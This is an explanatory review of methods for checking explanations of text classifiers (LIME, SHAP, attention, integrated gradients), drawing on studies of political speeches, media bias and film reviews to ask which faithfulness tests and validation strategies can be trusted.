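Before claiming that LIME and SHAP are complementary, a researcher should measure how much each method's results vary between runs on the same speech. LIME deletes words at random, so two runs can produce different lists of important words. If two LIME runs share 70% of their top ten words, and LIME and SHAP share 65%, most of the difference between the methods may be noise.

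The next step is to state what each method's extra words should do, and test it. In the example with "reform", occlusion implies that deleting this word alone changes the output more than deleting "unemployed" alone. SHAP implies that "unemployed" has the larger effect when averaged over all orders in which the words could appear. Running the classifier on the eight combinations of the three words confirms both, so these explanations are complementary. If LIME ranked "microchip" highly but changing the word never affected the output, even together with other words, LIME would be wrong about it.

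Complementary explanations should also be more useful together than separately. A forward prediction study could test this by showing some people one explanation and others both. In Hase and Bansal's study of film reviews, combining four kinds of explanation did not clearly help people more than the best single kind.

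## Do the different tests favour the same explanation method?

When studies put the same classifier and explanation methods through several tests, the best method usually depends on the test, and sometimes on small choices in how the test is run. If one method did best in comparisons with annotators' marks, in masking tests and in tests with readers, it would be a sensible default for political text, even though each test has flaws.

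### Expert words and attention heads

The closest evidence for political text comes from Chen, Zhang and colleagues, who in July 2026 compared explanations of media bias classifiers. They fine-tuned base and large BERT and RoBERTa models on BABE, a dataset in which experts marked the words that made a sentence biased. One version of each model learned only from the labels, and the other was also rewarded for attending to the words the experts had marked.

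They then scored the words using three attention-based methods. The simplest takes the last layer's attention from the token that summarises the sentence. The second is attention rollout. The third, gradient × attention, multiplies the last layer's attention by its gradient, so attention with no effect on the output counts for little.

Average AUROC against the experts' marks ranged from 0.43 to 0.69, where random scores would give 0.5. Both extremes came from RoBERTa-base with standard training, so changing only the explanation method, from rollout (0.43) to gradient × attention (0.69), moved the result from below chance to moderately good. Gradient × attention had the highest average for all eight trained models, although Chen and colleagues write that no method consistently dominates.

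The scores vary widely between sentences, with standard deviations of 0.16 to 0.32. With about 207 biased sentences in the test set, the averages have a margin of error of roughly 0.04. The 0.69 is therefore clearly above chance, but its difference from the 0.67 that RoBERTa-base reached with attention supervision is within that margin. Attention supervision acts directly on the last layer's attention, yet in both BERT models it lowered the match between this attention and the experts' marks to below chance.

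To study faithfulness, they used activation patching, which copies parts of a model's internal calculation from one run to another. The parts here are attention heads, the components that pass information between words. The base models have 144 heads and the large ones 384. The procedure has three steps:

1. Replace the experts' marked words with a marker for a hidden word, and record every head's output for the original and the masked sentence.
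2. Run the masked sentence again with one head's original output restored, and measure how far the probability of "biased" moves on average. Repeat this for every head and rank the heads by the size of the change.
3. Take the top heads, up to 30 of them, as a "circuit" and test them together.

The test looks at the gap between the average probability of "biased" for biased sentences and for unbiased ones:

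retention = gap(masked text, circuit restored) / |gap(original text)|

rescue = gap(masked text, circuit restored) − gap(original text, circuit replaced)

In the last term, the model reads the original text but the circuit's outputs come from the masked text. For RoBERTa-base with standard training, the original gap was 0.126. Restoring 30 heads in the masked text gave a gap of 0.036, so retention was 0.29. Replacing the same heads in the original text left a gap of 0.001, so rescue was 0.035.

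| Model and training | Best AUROC | Original gap | Retention, 10 heads | Retention, 30 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, standard | 0.58 | 0.306 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| BERT-base, supervised | 0.57 | 0.120 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| BERT-large, standard | 0.62 | 0.016 | 0.29 | 0.92 |
| BERT-large, supervised | 0.54 | 0.063 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| RoBERTa-base, standard | 0.69 | 0.126 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| RoBERTa-base, supervised | 0.67 | 0.087 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
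| RoBERTa-large, standard | 0.62 | 0.047 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| RoBERTa-large, supervised | 0.66 | 0.071 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The model whose explanations best matched the experts had almost no retention with up to ten heads, and only 0.09 with twenty. Chen and colleagues conclude that plausibility and faithfulness are distinct. That is true by definition, but eight models are too few to show much about how the two are related. The correlation between best AUROC and retention at 30 heads is −0.30, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.83 to 0.51 even if the eight models are treated as independent.

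The highest retention, 0.92, is the least trustworthy because it is a ratio of two tiny numbers. A gap of 0.016 is strangely small for BERT-large, which classified sentences well (its F1, averaged over the two classes, was 0.81). The probabilities came from a separate logistic regression trained on the model's final representations, and this regression seems to have approximated the classifier poorly.

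Retention describes the model rather than the explanation, so it is the same for all three attribution methods and can't favour any of them. A model whose computation is spread over a hundred heads will have low retention, even if someone has an accurate list of the words it relies on. The procedure also starts by masking the words the experts marked. If a classifier relied on a newspaper's name that the experts hadn't marked, the name would appear in both versions of the sentence, and the heads that process it would not stand out.

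With only one head restored, masking the experts' words reduced the gap between the classes from 0.126 to about zero in RoBERTa-base and from 0.306 to 0.056 in BERT-base. This hid just one or two words per biased sentence, so the models probably do depend on those words. Rollout's score of 0.43 would then be a fault of rollout rather than a sign that the model had other reasons. The evidence is indirect, because the marker itself may have changed the output. Masking each method's own top words would have been a more direct comparison.

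### Five tests on three kinds of network

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, did score every method on every test. Their study is old, but few later ones are as broad. They explained a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT on tweets, film reviews and pairs of sentences, using five trained copies of each network. The five tests measured the following:

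- whether the highest scores fall on the words that annotators marked;
- how quickly performance drops as more of the top-ranked words are masked, from none to all of them;
- how well the word scores predict the model's confidence;
- whether trained copies with similar internal activations get similar explanations for the same text;
- whether texts that produce similar activations in one model get similar explanations.

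The table gives results for BERT. "Size" and "mean" are two ways of turning each word's list of numbers into one score, as in the planted-cue tests. Higher is better in the first column and lower is better in the others.

| Method | Match with annotators, tweets | Masking, tweets | Error in predicted confidence, tweets | Masking, film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, size | 0.774 | 37.0 | 0.252 | 50.2 |
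| Gradient × input, mean | 0.620 | 55.5 | 0.237 | 64.5 |
| LIME | 0.745 | 42.2 | 0.232 | 59.0 |
| SHAP, by sampling | 0.716 | 53.0 | 0.169 | 65.8 |
| Occlusion | 0.710 | 52.2 | 0.247 | 69.0 |
| Random scores | 0.573 | 56.5 | 0.260 | 49.3 |

On tweets, the size of gradient × input did best on both agreement with annotators and masking, but was almost useless for predicting the model's confidence. SHAP predicted confidence best but was close to random on masking. Atanasova and colleagues expected SHAP, LIME and occlusion to do well on confidence, because all three compute their scores from changes in it. SHAP scores also add up to the model's output minus its average output, so a good result on this test may reflect little more than that property.

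No method in the table beat random masking on the film reviews, which average 835 words. The plain gradient only equalled it, at about 49. The same could happen with speeches, which are also often long. The test cannot show whether BERT's predictions on long texts depend on so many words that no short list stands out, or whether the methods work less well on them.

When Atanasova and colleagues averaged the five tests, gradient-based methods came first or second in all nine combinations of dataset and network, and LIME came first in two. The average gives agreement with annotators the same weight as masking, so it partly measures plausibility. The separate scores are more useful to an auditor who only wants to know what a party classifier relied on.

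### Metrics and readers on film reviews

Atanasova and colleagues compared the explanations with annotators' marks but did not ask anyone to use the explanations. In *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024) combined automatic tests with a study of 42 people. Their classifier was a linear support vector machine that used word counts to label film reviews as positive or negative.

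The faithfulness test measured how the classifier's output changed when words were altered, and correlated that change with the sum of the scores the explanation gave those words. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, LIME scored 0.91 and SHAP 0.78. With 10,000 words, LIME scored 0.92 and SHAP needed more memory than the computer had.

The human study compared LIME with anchors (words that nearly guarantee the output) and with two simple models that imitated the whole classifier, a logistic regression and a decision tree. Participants rated explanations of one review on a scale from 1 to 5, and for another review chose the explanation they trusted most.

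| Explanation | Mean satisfaction | People who trusted it most (of 39) |
|---|---|---|
| Words from the logistic regression | 3.04 | 27 |
| Rules from the decision tree | 2.96 | 9 |
| Anchors | 2.62 | 1 |
| LIME | 2.55 | 2 |

LIME had the lowest satisfaction despite its high faithfulness. Cesarini and colleagues judged anchors the most useful because people classified reviews faster when they saw them, but only one person trusted anchors most. Even the three human measures (satisfaction, usefulness and trust) therefore do not all favour the same method. Speed is also a doubtful measure of usefulness, since a reader who just follows a hint will be quick too. Trust seemed to depend on whether the words in the explanation suited the subject, and one participant chose the decision tree because its words were "really related to the movie".

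Because the classifier was linear, the researchers could have compared LIME's scores with the classifier's weights, and then asked whether people preferred the more accurate explanations. This would have been the most informative check, but they left it out.

Newer software makes such comparisons easier to run, but different tests still favour different methods. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that applies eight explanation methods and a range of tests to a text classifier. Its case study used film reviews and a multilingual version of RoBERTa fine-tuned for sentiment analysis. DeepLIFT had the best faithfulness scores overall, and SHAP matched annotators best. Integrated gradients did best on complexity, which measures how much an explanation concentrates credit on a few words.

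Complexity measures how easy an explanation is to read, not whether it is correct. A method that gave all the credit to one random word would get a perfect score, and the correct explanation of a speech whose evidence is spread over forty words would score badly.

DeYoung and colleagues' benchmark also includes film reviews with human rationales, and on these LIME had higher comprehensiveness than attention or gradients. In Atanasova and colleagues' results for BERT, LIME did worse than random masking on film reviews. The studies used different networks, altered different shares of the words and measured different outcomes (probability in the first, classification performance in the second), so the results could both be correct. But if the ranking changes between two studies of film reviews, a researcher has little reason to expect it to hold for manifestos.

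### Tests of the tests

When tests disagree, one of them may simply be worse. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) gives the example of the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". On this sentence, LIME ranks first of four explanation methods when measured by how many top-ranked words it takes to flip the label, but last when measured by sufficiency.

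They propose judging a measure by its diagnosticity, the probability that it prefers the more faithful of two explanations:

D(F) = P(F prefers u to v | u is more faithful than v)

It is hard to find pairs in which u is known to be more faithful, because that is what the measures are supposed to determine. Chan and colleagues therefore took u from a real explanation method, such as LIME or integrated gradients, filled v with random scores, and assumed that u was very likely to be more faithful. They created 8,000 such pairs for each combination of model and dataset, using film reviews, single sentences from reviews, and news topics.

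| Measure | BERT | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% |
| Probability rises as more important words return | 73.3% | 74.9% |
| Words with higher scores cause larger drops | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| Share of words deleted before the label flips | 67.6% | 64.0% |
| Deleting the top word flips the label | 8.1% | 10.5% |

Choosing at random would get 50%. The last measure falls far below this because deleting one word rarely changes the label, so most pairs are ties, which count as failures. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which also need only five runs of the model per text. Still, for BERT, comprehensiveness rated a real method no higher than random scores in nearly a quarter of pairs.

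Some of these failures may come from the explanation methods. If the real method is better than random scores in only 90% of pairs, and a measure orders any pair correctly 80% of the time, the measure's diagnosticity will be 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%, about what sufficiency scored. The assumption that real methods beat random scores is also questionable. Two of the six methods average the gradient or integrated gradients over the numbers that represent each word, and in Bastings and colleagues' planted-cue tests, the mean of BERT's gradient ranked a decisive token first in only 41% of texts.

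*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) applies the same idea to "soft" tests, which weaken words to different degrees instead of removing them. It reports an average diagnosticity of 0.529 for soft comprehensiveness, against 0.394 for the usual version, and 0.462 for soft sufficiency, against 0.349. Dhaini and colleagues' tool uses soft tests for this reason. Even the improved values are low, however, and the measures still ranked explanation methods differently. Diagnosticity also varied more between tasks than between explanation methods, so a measure that does well on news topics may do poorly on speeches.

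An error rate of one in four matters most to someone checking the explanation of a single speech, because random errors largely cancel over many speeches. If a measure ranks two methods correctly on only 60% of speeches and its errors are independent, it has a more than 99% chance of ranking the better method higher on most speeches in a sample of 200. Averaging does not help if the measure systematically favours one method.

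*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this favouritism by comparing three methods on a BERT model trained on film review sentences. Occlusion deletes a word, Marg averages over likely replacements for it, and HEDGE scores groups of words while replacing the rest with padding. The table shows the average fall in the model's output when the test altered words in each of these ways.

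| How the test alters the text | Occlusion | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes important words | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Replaces important words with likely ones | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 |
| Replaces unimportant words with padding | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.978 |

Each method scores best on the test that most resembles its own calculation. Like Rawal and colleagues, Ju and colleagues object that such a test measures how similar two methods are, and they conclude that researchers should not use it to rank them. This goes a little too far. If a political scientist wants to know how a classifier's output changes when a phrase is removed from a speech, a deletion test is appropriate, and occlusion's advantage on it is legitimate. The ranking becomes misleading when someone reports it as a general ranking of faithfulness.

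They also find faults in other tests, and warn against judging explanations by how well they match human reasons. After training BERT to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage, they removed the questions. The model kept its original answer 64% of the time, although any human annotator would have considered the question essential.

Ju and colleagues also object to tests that change a few words and expect the explanation to stay the same, because the model may have switched to other evidence without changing its label. If "benefits" is replaced with "welfare" in a speech, a classifier may still predict Party A but rely on "unemployed" instead, and a faithful explanation should then change. Comparing activations, as Atanasova and colleagues did, partly addresses this problem, but it assumes that similar activations mean similar reasons.

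### Where the checking stops

Researchers can run some checks on a measure without knowing any correct explanation. The measure's score should barely change when they add a little noise to an explanation, and it should usually fall when they shuffle the importance scores among the words. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) offers a framework called MetaQuantus for identifying reliable measures.

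Checks of this kind can expose a bad measure, but a bad measure can also pass them. For example, suppose a measure is the share of an explanation's credit that goes to nouns. A little noise hardly changes this share, and shuffling lowers it for any method that favours nouns, so the measure would pass both checks even though calculating it doesn't involve running the classifier.

Chan and colleagues' approach is partly circular. They trust the measures because established explanation methods score better on them, but researchers trust those methods partly because of such scores. Testing the measures on a model whose reasons are known independently would avoid this problem, and Chan and colleagues suggest using linear regression in future work. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) similarly edits language models to test measures of explanations written in words.

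For party labels, a researcher could use the planted token "qav" to measure diagnosticity. She would take the 196 speeches in which swapping the token flipped the prediction and write two explanations for each. One ranks "qav" first, and the other is identical except that the scores of "qav" and a randomly chosen word are exchanged. If comprehensiveness rates the first explanation as better in 190 speeches, its diagnosticity is 97%. No explanation method is involved, so the result doesn't depend on whether LIME or integrated gradients works. The researcher could repeat this for every measure she plans to use and drop those that often rate the wrong explanation as better.

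The result would still come from a classifier with an unusually simple reason for its predictions. Spreading the planted cue over several common words would bring the check closer to real speeches. But the researcher eventually has to assume that a measure that works on models she understands also works on the one she doesn't.

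## Can explanations of a whole party or ideology be checked against political knowledge?

Political scientists are often more interested in how Social Democrats speak in general than in why a classifier assigned one speech to the party. For this they need a class explanation, which summarises what the model relies on for the whole party. Comparing a class explanation with political knowledge isn't enough to show whether it describes the model accurately. Class explanations seem easier to check than explanations of single speeches because scholars already know a good deal about what the parties stand for. However, a list of words can match that knowledge even if the model doesn't rely on those words, and scholars may be surprised by an accurate explanation.

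### From single speeches to a whole party

A linear classifier's weights are a class explanation, since each word has one weight that applies to every speech. For a neural network, researchers usually run LIME or SHAP on many speeches and combine the scores. The top-ranked words can depend on how the scores are combined, as shown by these invented scores for three words that count towards the same party.

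| Word | Speeches containing it | Total score | Average score | Largest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| also | 800 | 8.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| unemployed | 100 | 5.00 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| peace | 3 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.15 |

"Also" has the highest total, "peace" the highest average and "unemployed" the highest single score. Even if the scores for the individual speeches are all accurate, these three measures give different explanations of the class. The total suits a researcher who wants to know what drives most of the model's decisions. The average picks out words that matter a lot whenever they occur, though three speeches are little evidence about a party. The highest single score describes only one speech.

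Evkoski and Pollak chose the largest score for their neural model because totals favour common words, and left averaging for later work.

### Social Democrats and Moderates in the Riksdag

Saynova and colleagues studied debates in the Swedish parliament, the Riksdag, from 1993 to 2018. They started with 104,842 speeches by Social Democrats and 62,160 by Moderates, the two main parties. Speakers constantly refer to their opponents, which reveals their own party, so the researchers removed words containing the stems of party names and words that an automatic tagger had marked as political people, though they acknowledge that some references remained. They also dropped speeches under 50 words, which were mostly procedural, and discarded enough Social Democratic speeches to balance the classes. This left 108,169 speeches for training, 12,019 for testing and 2,000 for the explanations.

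A fine-tuned BERT classified 78.4% of the test speeches correctly. A logistic regression on single words reached 76.9%, and adding phrases of two or three words did not improve it. The class explanations of BERT took four steps:

1. Run LIME on each of the 2,000 speeches that BERT classified correctly, and keep the ten highest-scoring words.
2. Put each word on the list of the party that its score supports. A word can be on both lists.
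3. Drop words that occur in only one or two speeches, and sort the rest.
4. Print the passages in which the top words occur, with 20 words on either side.

After the rare words had gone, 1,456 words remained for the Moderates and 1,334 for the Social Democrats. The researchers sorted them in two ways. One divides a word's total LIME score by how often the word occurs:

hⱼ = (1/mⱼ) Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ

Here Wᵢⱼ is the score of word j in speech i, and mⱼ is the number of times the word occurs in the 2,000 speeches. The other way uses word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words, learned from general Swedish text. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which these lists differ most, and each word's position along that direction determines its rank.

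| Rank | Moderates, LIME average | Moderates, embeddings | Social Democrats, LIME average | Social Democrats, embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left-wing government | expenditure area | the deliberation | the budget bill |
| 2 | poverty alleviation | the budget bill | Moderate-led | labour market policy |
| 3 | benefits dependency | employment tax credit | kd (Christian Democrats) | samlingspartiet (the Moderates) |
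| 4 | of peace | unemployment insurance | the tax cuts | youth unemployment |
| 5 | able to work | tax increases | the bourgeois parties | tax cuts |

The lists included "Moderate-led", "kd" and "samlingspartiet", which are references to other parties that the data cleaning missed. Class explanations are useful for finding such leftovers, and people can do this without a theory of what the parties stand for.

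The lists are less reliable as evidence of how BERT works. The embedding method uses LIME only to choose the candidate words, then ranks them roughly by how specialised they are. If 1,400 random words from the debates were ranked this way, terms about budgets and taxes would probably come top too. Researchers should run that control before treating the top words as a finding. The method also divides by the number of occurrences, which pushes common words down, so "also" could hardly reach the top of these lists, however much BERT relied on it.

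Another result suggests that common words matter a great deal. For each of the 2,000 speeches, Saynova and colleagues added up the positions of its ten explanation words along the embedding direction. The sum leaned towards specialised political terms in only 211 speeches. BERT classified 88.2% of these correctly, compared with 79.0% of the other 1,789. This 9.2-point gap has a margin of error of about five points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers take it as a sign that policy words go with more reliable predictions, although speeches about taxes or unemployment may just be easier to classify.

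For the other 89% of speeches, LIME's explanations leaned towards general vocabulary. The exact share depends on the zero point used in the calculation, but anyone who read only the tops of the lists would be misled about how BERT classifies most speeches.

Saynova and colleagues compared their method with SP-LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced along with LIME. SP-LIME selects a few speeches whose explanations together cover as many of the important words as possible. The explanation of the first speech it selected consisted mainly of words like "is", "the", "as" and "we", along with "NATO membership" and "the coalition government". Saynova and colleagues consider this an overemphasis on stop words (very common words that text researchers often discard). A political scientist learns little from such a list, but it may describe BERT more accurately. The researchers leave measuring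 this faithfulness to future work.

They could have tested their procedure on the logistic regression, whose weights they had already examined. That model is also only 1.5 points less accurate than BERT, so a political scientist might do better to read its weights and skip LIME.

### What two readers could tell from 100 speeches

Saynova and colleagues also asked two people to guess the party behind each of 100 speeches. One was right 58% of the time and the other 56%. If half the speeches came from each party, guessing would give 50% on average with a standard error of 5 points, so 58% would be only 1.6 standard errors above chance. But the sample may not have been balanced. If the researchers drew it from the full collection, in which 63% of speeches are Social Democratic, a person who always answered "Social Democrat" would probably have scored higher than both readers.

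The paper reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.4, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, but does not say whose agreement it measures. A reader with 58% accuracy on a balanced sample would have a kappa of only 0.16 with the true labels, and it would still be below 0.4 in a sample with 63% Social Democrats. We can therefore infer that the reported figure measures agreement between the two readers.

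If the sample was balanced and the readers each chose the two parties about equally often, a kappa of 0.4 means that they gave the same answer for about 70 of every 100 speeches. Their accuracy implies that both were right on about 42 of these and both wrong on about 28. If their mistakes had been unrelated, they would have agreed on only about 51. The readers therefore agreed with each other more often than they were right, presumably because they shared ideas about how the parties talk that were often wrong. The researchers suggest that the readers looked mainly for clues about policy.

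The effect was measured with only two readers and 100 speeches, so its size is uncertain, but it is still a reason to be cautious about using readers to validate a class explanation. Two people may both find a list of words typical of the Moderates because they share a stereotype of the party.

### Expected words and surprising words

Saynova and colleagues first checked their lists for face validity, which means that a measure appears to measure what it should. Most of the top words concern taxes and employment, the main subjects that divide left and right in Sweden. The researchers then looked for construct validity, or evidence that the results are informative about the thing being measured. They read the top words in context and gave two passages containing "labour market policy". Both passages call for new or better measures, as the researchers would expect from Social Democrats.

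Both stages make it hard for an explanation to fail. "Tax cuts" is near the top of a Social Democratic list and "tax increases" near the top of a Moderate one. Parties both attack their opponents' policies and promote their own, so the reverse would also have made sense. One of the two passages also includes a call for a good business climate, which a Moderate could easily have made. To show that the context is typical of Social Democrats, the researchers would need to compare it with passages in which Moderates use the same term. Even then, they would not know whether BERT used the context.

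The reasoning becomes circular when researchers accept the words they expected as proof that the model has learned politics and dismiss the others as noise. *POPOLARE*, a framework for Italian Senate speeches from 2013 to 2022, contains a clear case. Its labels came from Gemini, Google's language model, which was given three examples and then labelled 10,840 speeches as left, centre or right and for four traits of populism. The researchers compared Gemini's labels with human labels on 50 speeches. The reported errors imply that Gemini was wrong about people-centrism in 10 of the 50, so its true error rate for that trait could be between about 11% and 33%. Explanations of a classifier trained on these labels can at best show what separates the speeches Gemini labelled left from those it labelled right.

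The researchers then examined a linear classifier that placed speakers on the left, in the centre or on the right. "Quando" (when) had one of the largest weights for all three groups, positive for the centre and right and negative for the left. They call this behaviour bizarre, but the weights show that the model does use the word, and the researchers could have checked whether centrist and right-wing senators say it more often. In a SHAP explanation of one correct prediction, "presidente" (president) and "stato" (state) lowered the score. The researchers take this as confirmation that the model recognises people-centrism, although senators also use "presidente" to address the chair.

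The Slovenian study shows how a sensible reading can be wrong. Evkoski and Pollak conclude that the left uses concepts such as unity and that the right emphasises Slovenia. In their neural model, the words with the largest SHAP values include "Združeni" (united) for the left, and "Novi" (new) and several forms of "Slovenia" and "Slovenian" for the right. Their linear classifier, which can also use phrases, relies on "združen levica", "nov slovenija" and "slovenski demokratski stranka", which are the names of the United Left, New Slovenia and the Slovenian Democratic Party. Some of the apparent references to unity and nation may therefore be fragments of party names. Retraining with the party names replaced would show how much of the pattern remains.

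Researchers can also remove surprising words from a model's input. For their linear classifier, Evkoski and Pollak removed stop words and any word that occurred in more than 35% of speeches, so its class explanation could not have included "also". Their neural model's input kept the common words, though it was limited to the first 512 tokens of each speech, and the model's top words include "in", "or" and "not".

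This practice is usually defended on the grounds that common words carry no useful information. Dickinson (2026), in *Stop Removing Stopwords*, tested this claim on US Supreme Court opinions. Logistic regressions predicted whether a decision was liberal or conservative, with an F1 of 0.68, and whether it rested on constitutional law, with an F1 of 0.92. In each of twelve tests, removing one of three standard lists of stop words lowered the score. The largest fall was 0.017, none was statistically significant, and the tests overlap heavily, so the results are weak evidence that common words carry ideological information, but they don't support dismissing those words either.

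Sulollari and colleagues got the opposite result from the other parliamentary studies. They tried SHAP and discretized integrated gradients (DIG), a version of integrated gradients for text, on their Austrian classifier, and report without further detail that the methods "failed to provide meaningful insights". The top words may have varied from speech to speech, or they may have been mostly common words, in which case the explanations could have been faithful but uninformative about the parties. Even this brief report is valuable, because researchers who get an unconvincing list have little reason to publish it. If most leave such lists out, the published ones will make the methods look better than they are.

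### Predictions made in advance

Dickinson, citing Grimmer and Stewart (2013), writes that researchers in political text analysis must always validate the choices they make in automated content analysis against the task those choices serve. When the task is to describe parties, showing that the classifier is accurate is not enough. The description also needs a test that could show it to be wrong.

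A researcher could mix the top 25 words for the Moderates with the top 25 for the Social Democrats and ask political scientists to assign each word to a party without seeing the original lists. Guessing would get 25 right on average, and an expert would need at least 33 for a result that is unlikely to be chance. The researcher could also show other experts the two lists with the party names swapped. If they find the swapped lists just as convincing, experts' approval of the original lists is very weak evidence that the words fit the parties. A good result in the first test would show that the words fit what experts know about the parties, but the researcher would need a separate test to show that the model uses those words.

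In *AI Explainability in Classifying Political Speeches and Interviews*, Reyes (2026) took ten expectations from earlier linguistics research, for example that speeches have more complex sentences and interviews have more interjections. The 1,089 texts came mostly from US presidents and vice-presidents, and the classifiers separated speeches from interviews, not one party from another. Three of the ten features differed significantly between speeches and interviews. Interjections and discourse markers (words like "however") were more common in interviews, as expected, but interviews also had the more complex sentences. Only the difference in interjections would remain significant after a strict correction for ten comparisons. Even so, a researcher who relied on the literature might have rejected a correct explanation that linked complex sentences to interviews.

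Reyes then trained one BERT model on the original texts and another on texts with names replaced by markers such as "PERSON" and "ORG", to make the second model rely less on subject matter. To explain the models, Reyes grouped the words' SHAP scores by linguistic feature, and reports that nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "globalization"), discourse markers, personal pronouns and interjections were important. Grouping is a promising way to describe style, which a list of single words describes poorly.

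The groups depend on the quality of their word lists, and the list of interjections includes "thank" and "kid". Reyes also averaged the absolute values of the scores, so the averages cannot show whether a feature counted towards speeches or interviews. Reyes had dropped sentence complexity, the feature that contradicted the literature, as redundant, so the SHAP analysis did not include it.

### Errors that match political history

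Researchers can also use political knowledge to check a classifier's errors. When Sulollari and colleagues combined each Austrian member's speeches, their model assigned 22 Social Democrats to other parties, including 19 to the conservative People's Party, with which the Social Democrats had often governed. Sulollari and colleagues suggest that ministers and members adapt their language to their coalition partner because both parties have to defend the same policies.

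The explanation is plausible, but the Social Democrats governed with the People's Party for much of the period, so many members whom the model classified correctly must have been in the same coalitions. A fairer test would compare how often the model confuses the two parties for the same members in and out of government. The researchers also explain individual errors by the members' biographies, such as a conservative's links to a workers' association, but most politicians have something in their past that would fit another party.

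A few cases are more convincing because the facts leave less room for interpretation. The model assigned two members listed under the People's Party to the right-wing Freedom Party, and the records turned out to be wrong: both belonged to the Freedom Party. It also assigned a member listed under the Freedom Party to the Social Democrats, and he was in fact a Social Democrat. Alexander Zach, listed as a Social Democrat, belonged to a small liberal party, the Liberal Forum. The model placed him in NEOS, the party with which the Liberal Forum later merged.

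One pair of speeches comes closer to showing what the model responds to. Claudia Schmied, a Social Democratic education minister, defended all-day childcare in both. The model assigned the speech that stressed parents' freedom of choice to the People's Party, and the one that stressed social inequality to her own party. The speeches may differ in many other ways, but the researchers could test whether the arguments mattered by swapping them in a larger number of speeches.

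All these cases concern the model's outputs and don't show which words produced them. A researcher could test a class explanation in the same way by deriving a prediction from it. For example, if "inequality" is on the list because it separates the two parties, the gap in how often the parties use it should shrink when they govern together.

### Stability over retraining

A word may rank highest in a class explanation only because of the particular speeches in the training data or the random numbers used at the start of training. In *Explaining Classes through Word Attributions* (2021), researchers measured this by training a multilingual neural model 100 times to sort web texts into eight genres. Each time, they randomly split the same 38,760 documents into training and validation sets. They used integrated gradients to find the top words in correctly classified texts, averaged each word's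 scores, and kept only words selected in a large enough share of the runs.

Many words passed the filter. "Question", "forum" and "answer" appeared in every run for interactive discussions. No word passed for spoken texts, a genre the models also recognised poorly, with an average F1 of 0.26 that varied widely between runs. An empty list is correct for a class that the models have not learned reliably, but a single run would still have produced a ranking. The same filter would be useful for small parties. The Austrian model assigned no members to the short-lived party PILZ, but SHAP could still have ranked words for it.

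A stable word can still be a quirk of the dataset. "Psalms" appeared in 94% of runs for opinion pieces and "Monday" in all of them, probably because the collection happened to contain certain kinds of blogs. Every run used the same documents, so the same quirk could appear each time. In the Slovenian debates, the surname "grims" would probably pass the filter too. The filter also can't detect a bias in the explanation method, because that bias would recur in all 100 runs.

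Training a large model a hundred times may be impractical, but a handful of runs gives only weak evidence. If a word appears in all five of five runs, we can be 95% confident only that it would appear in more than about 55% of all possible runs. If it appears in all 20 of 20 runs, the figure is 86%.

### Testing on a later period

Testing on speeches from a later parliament would check for more than chance patterns, because some quirks disappear when governments and members change. The Swedish, Slovenian and Austrian studies all cover several years, but none sets aside a later period for testing. Sulollari and colleagues did at least test their model on members who were not in its training data. Saynova and colleagues describe no such separation, and warn that patterns in stop words may come from a few frequent speakers.

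The choice of periods matters as much as the time between them. The Social Democrats and the Moderates both led Swedish governments between 1993 and 2018. A researcher could build the class explanations from years when the Social Democrats governed, then count how many of each party's top words it still used more than its rival when the Moderates were in power. Words that mark the opposition, such as complaints about the government, should become more common in the other party's speech, while words that reflect ideology should remain more common in the same party's. "Moderate-led" would be an obvious candidate for the first group, and "benefits dependency" perhaps for the second.

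This comparison needs only word counts, so it tests what the explanation implies about the parties. To find out whether the patterns the model relies on also last, the researcher would have to run the old classifier on the later speeches and check whether it is still as accurate.

### Acting on the explanation

If a class explanation correctly identifies a cue that belongs only to one dataset, removing that cue should make the model work better on other datasets. González Silot, Martínez Cámara and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Enhancing Disinformation Detection with Explainable AI and Named Entity Replacement*. They trained a RoBERTa model to separate true from false tweets about COVID-19 in the Constraint dataset. SHAP gave high scores to "$" and "URL", which were left over from the marker that had replaced web links, and later to names such as "Rwanda" and "Netflix".

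The researchers removed links, hashtags, emoticons and user names, replaced every named person, organisation and place with its category, and retrained the model. They then repeated the comparison with two other datasets, CTF and COVID-19 Fake News. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the two classes.

| Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Constraint | 98.50 | 96.95 |
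| Constraint | CTF | 31.49 | 54.00 |
| Constraint | COVID-19 Fake News | 55.04 | 58.98 |
| CTF | CTF | 96.50 | 96.50 |
| CTF | Constraint | 26.10 | 66.31 |
| CTF | COVID-19 Fake News | 30.95 | 41.89 |
| COVID-19 Fake News | COVID-19 Fake News | 99.14 | 90.29 |
| COVID-19 Fake News | CTF | 54.16 | 52.93 |
| COVID-19 Fake News | Constraint | 25.37 | 66.71 |

Scores on unfamiliar datasets rose in five of six tests, twice by about 40 points. The original models had done very badly on these datasets. Giving every tweet in Constraint the same label would score about 33, and two of the original models scored below that, so some of the cues they used may have indicated the wrong label in the new data. This problem was not visible in the scores on familiar data, which were 96 and above.

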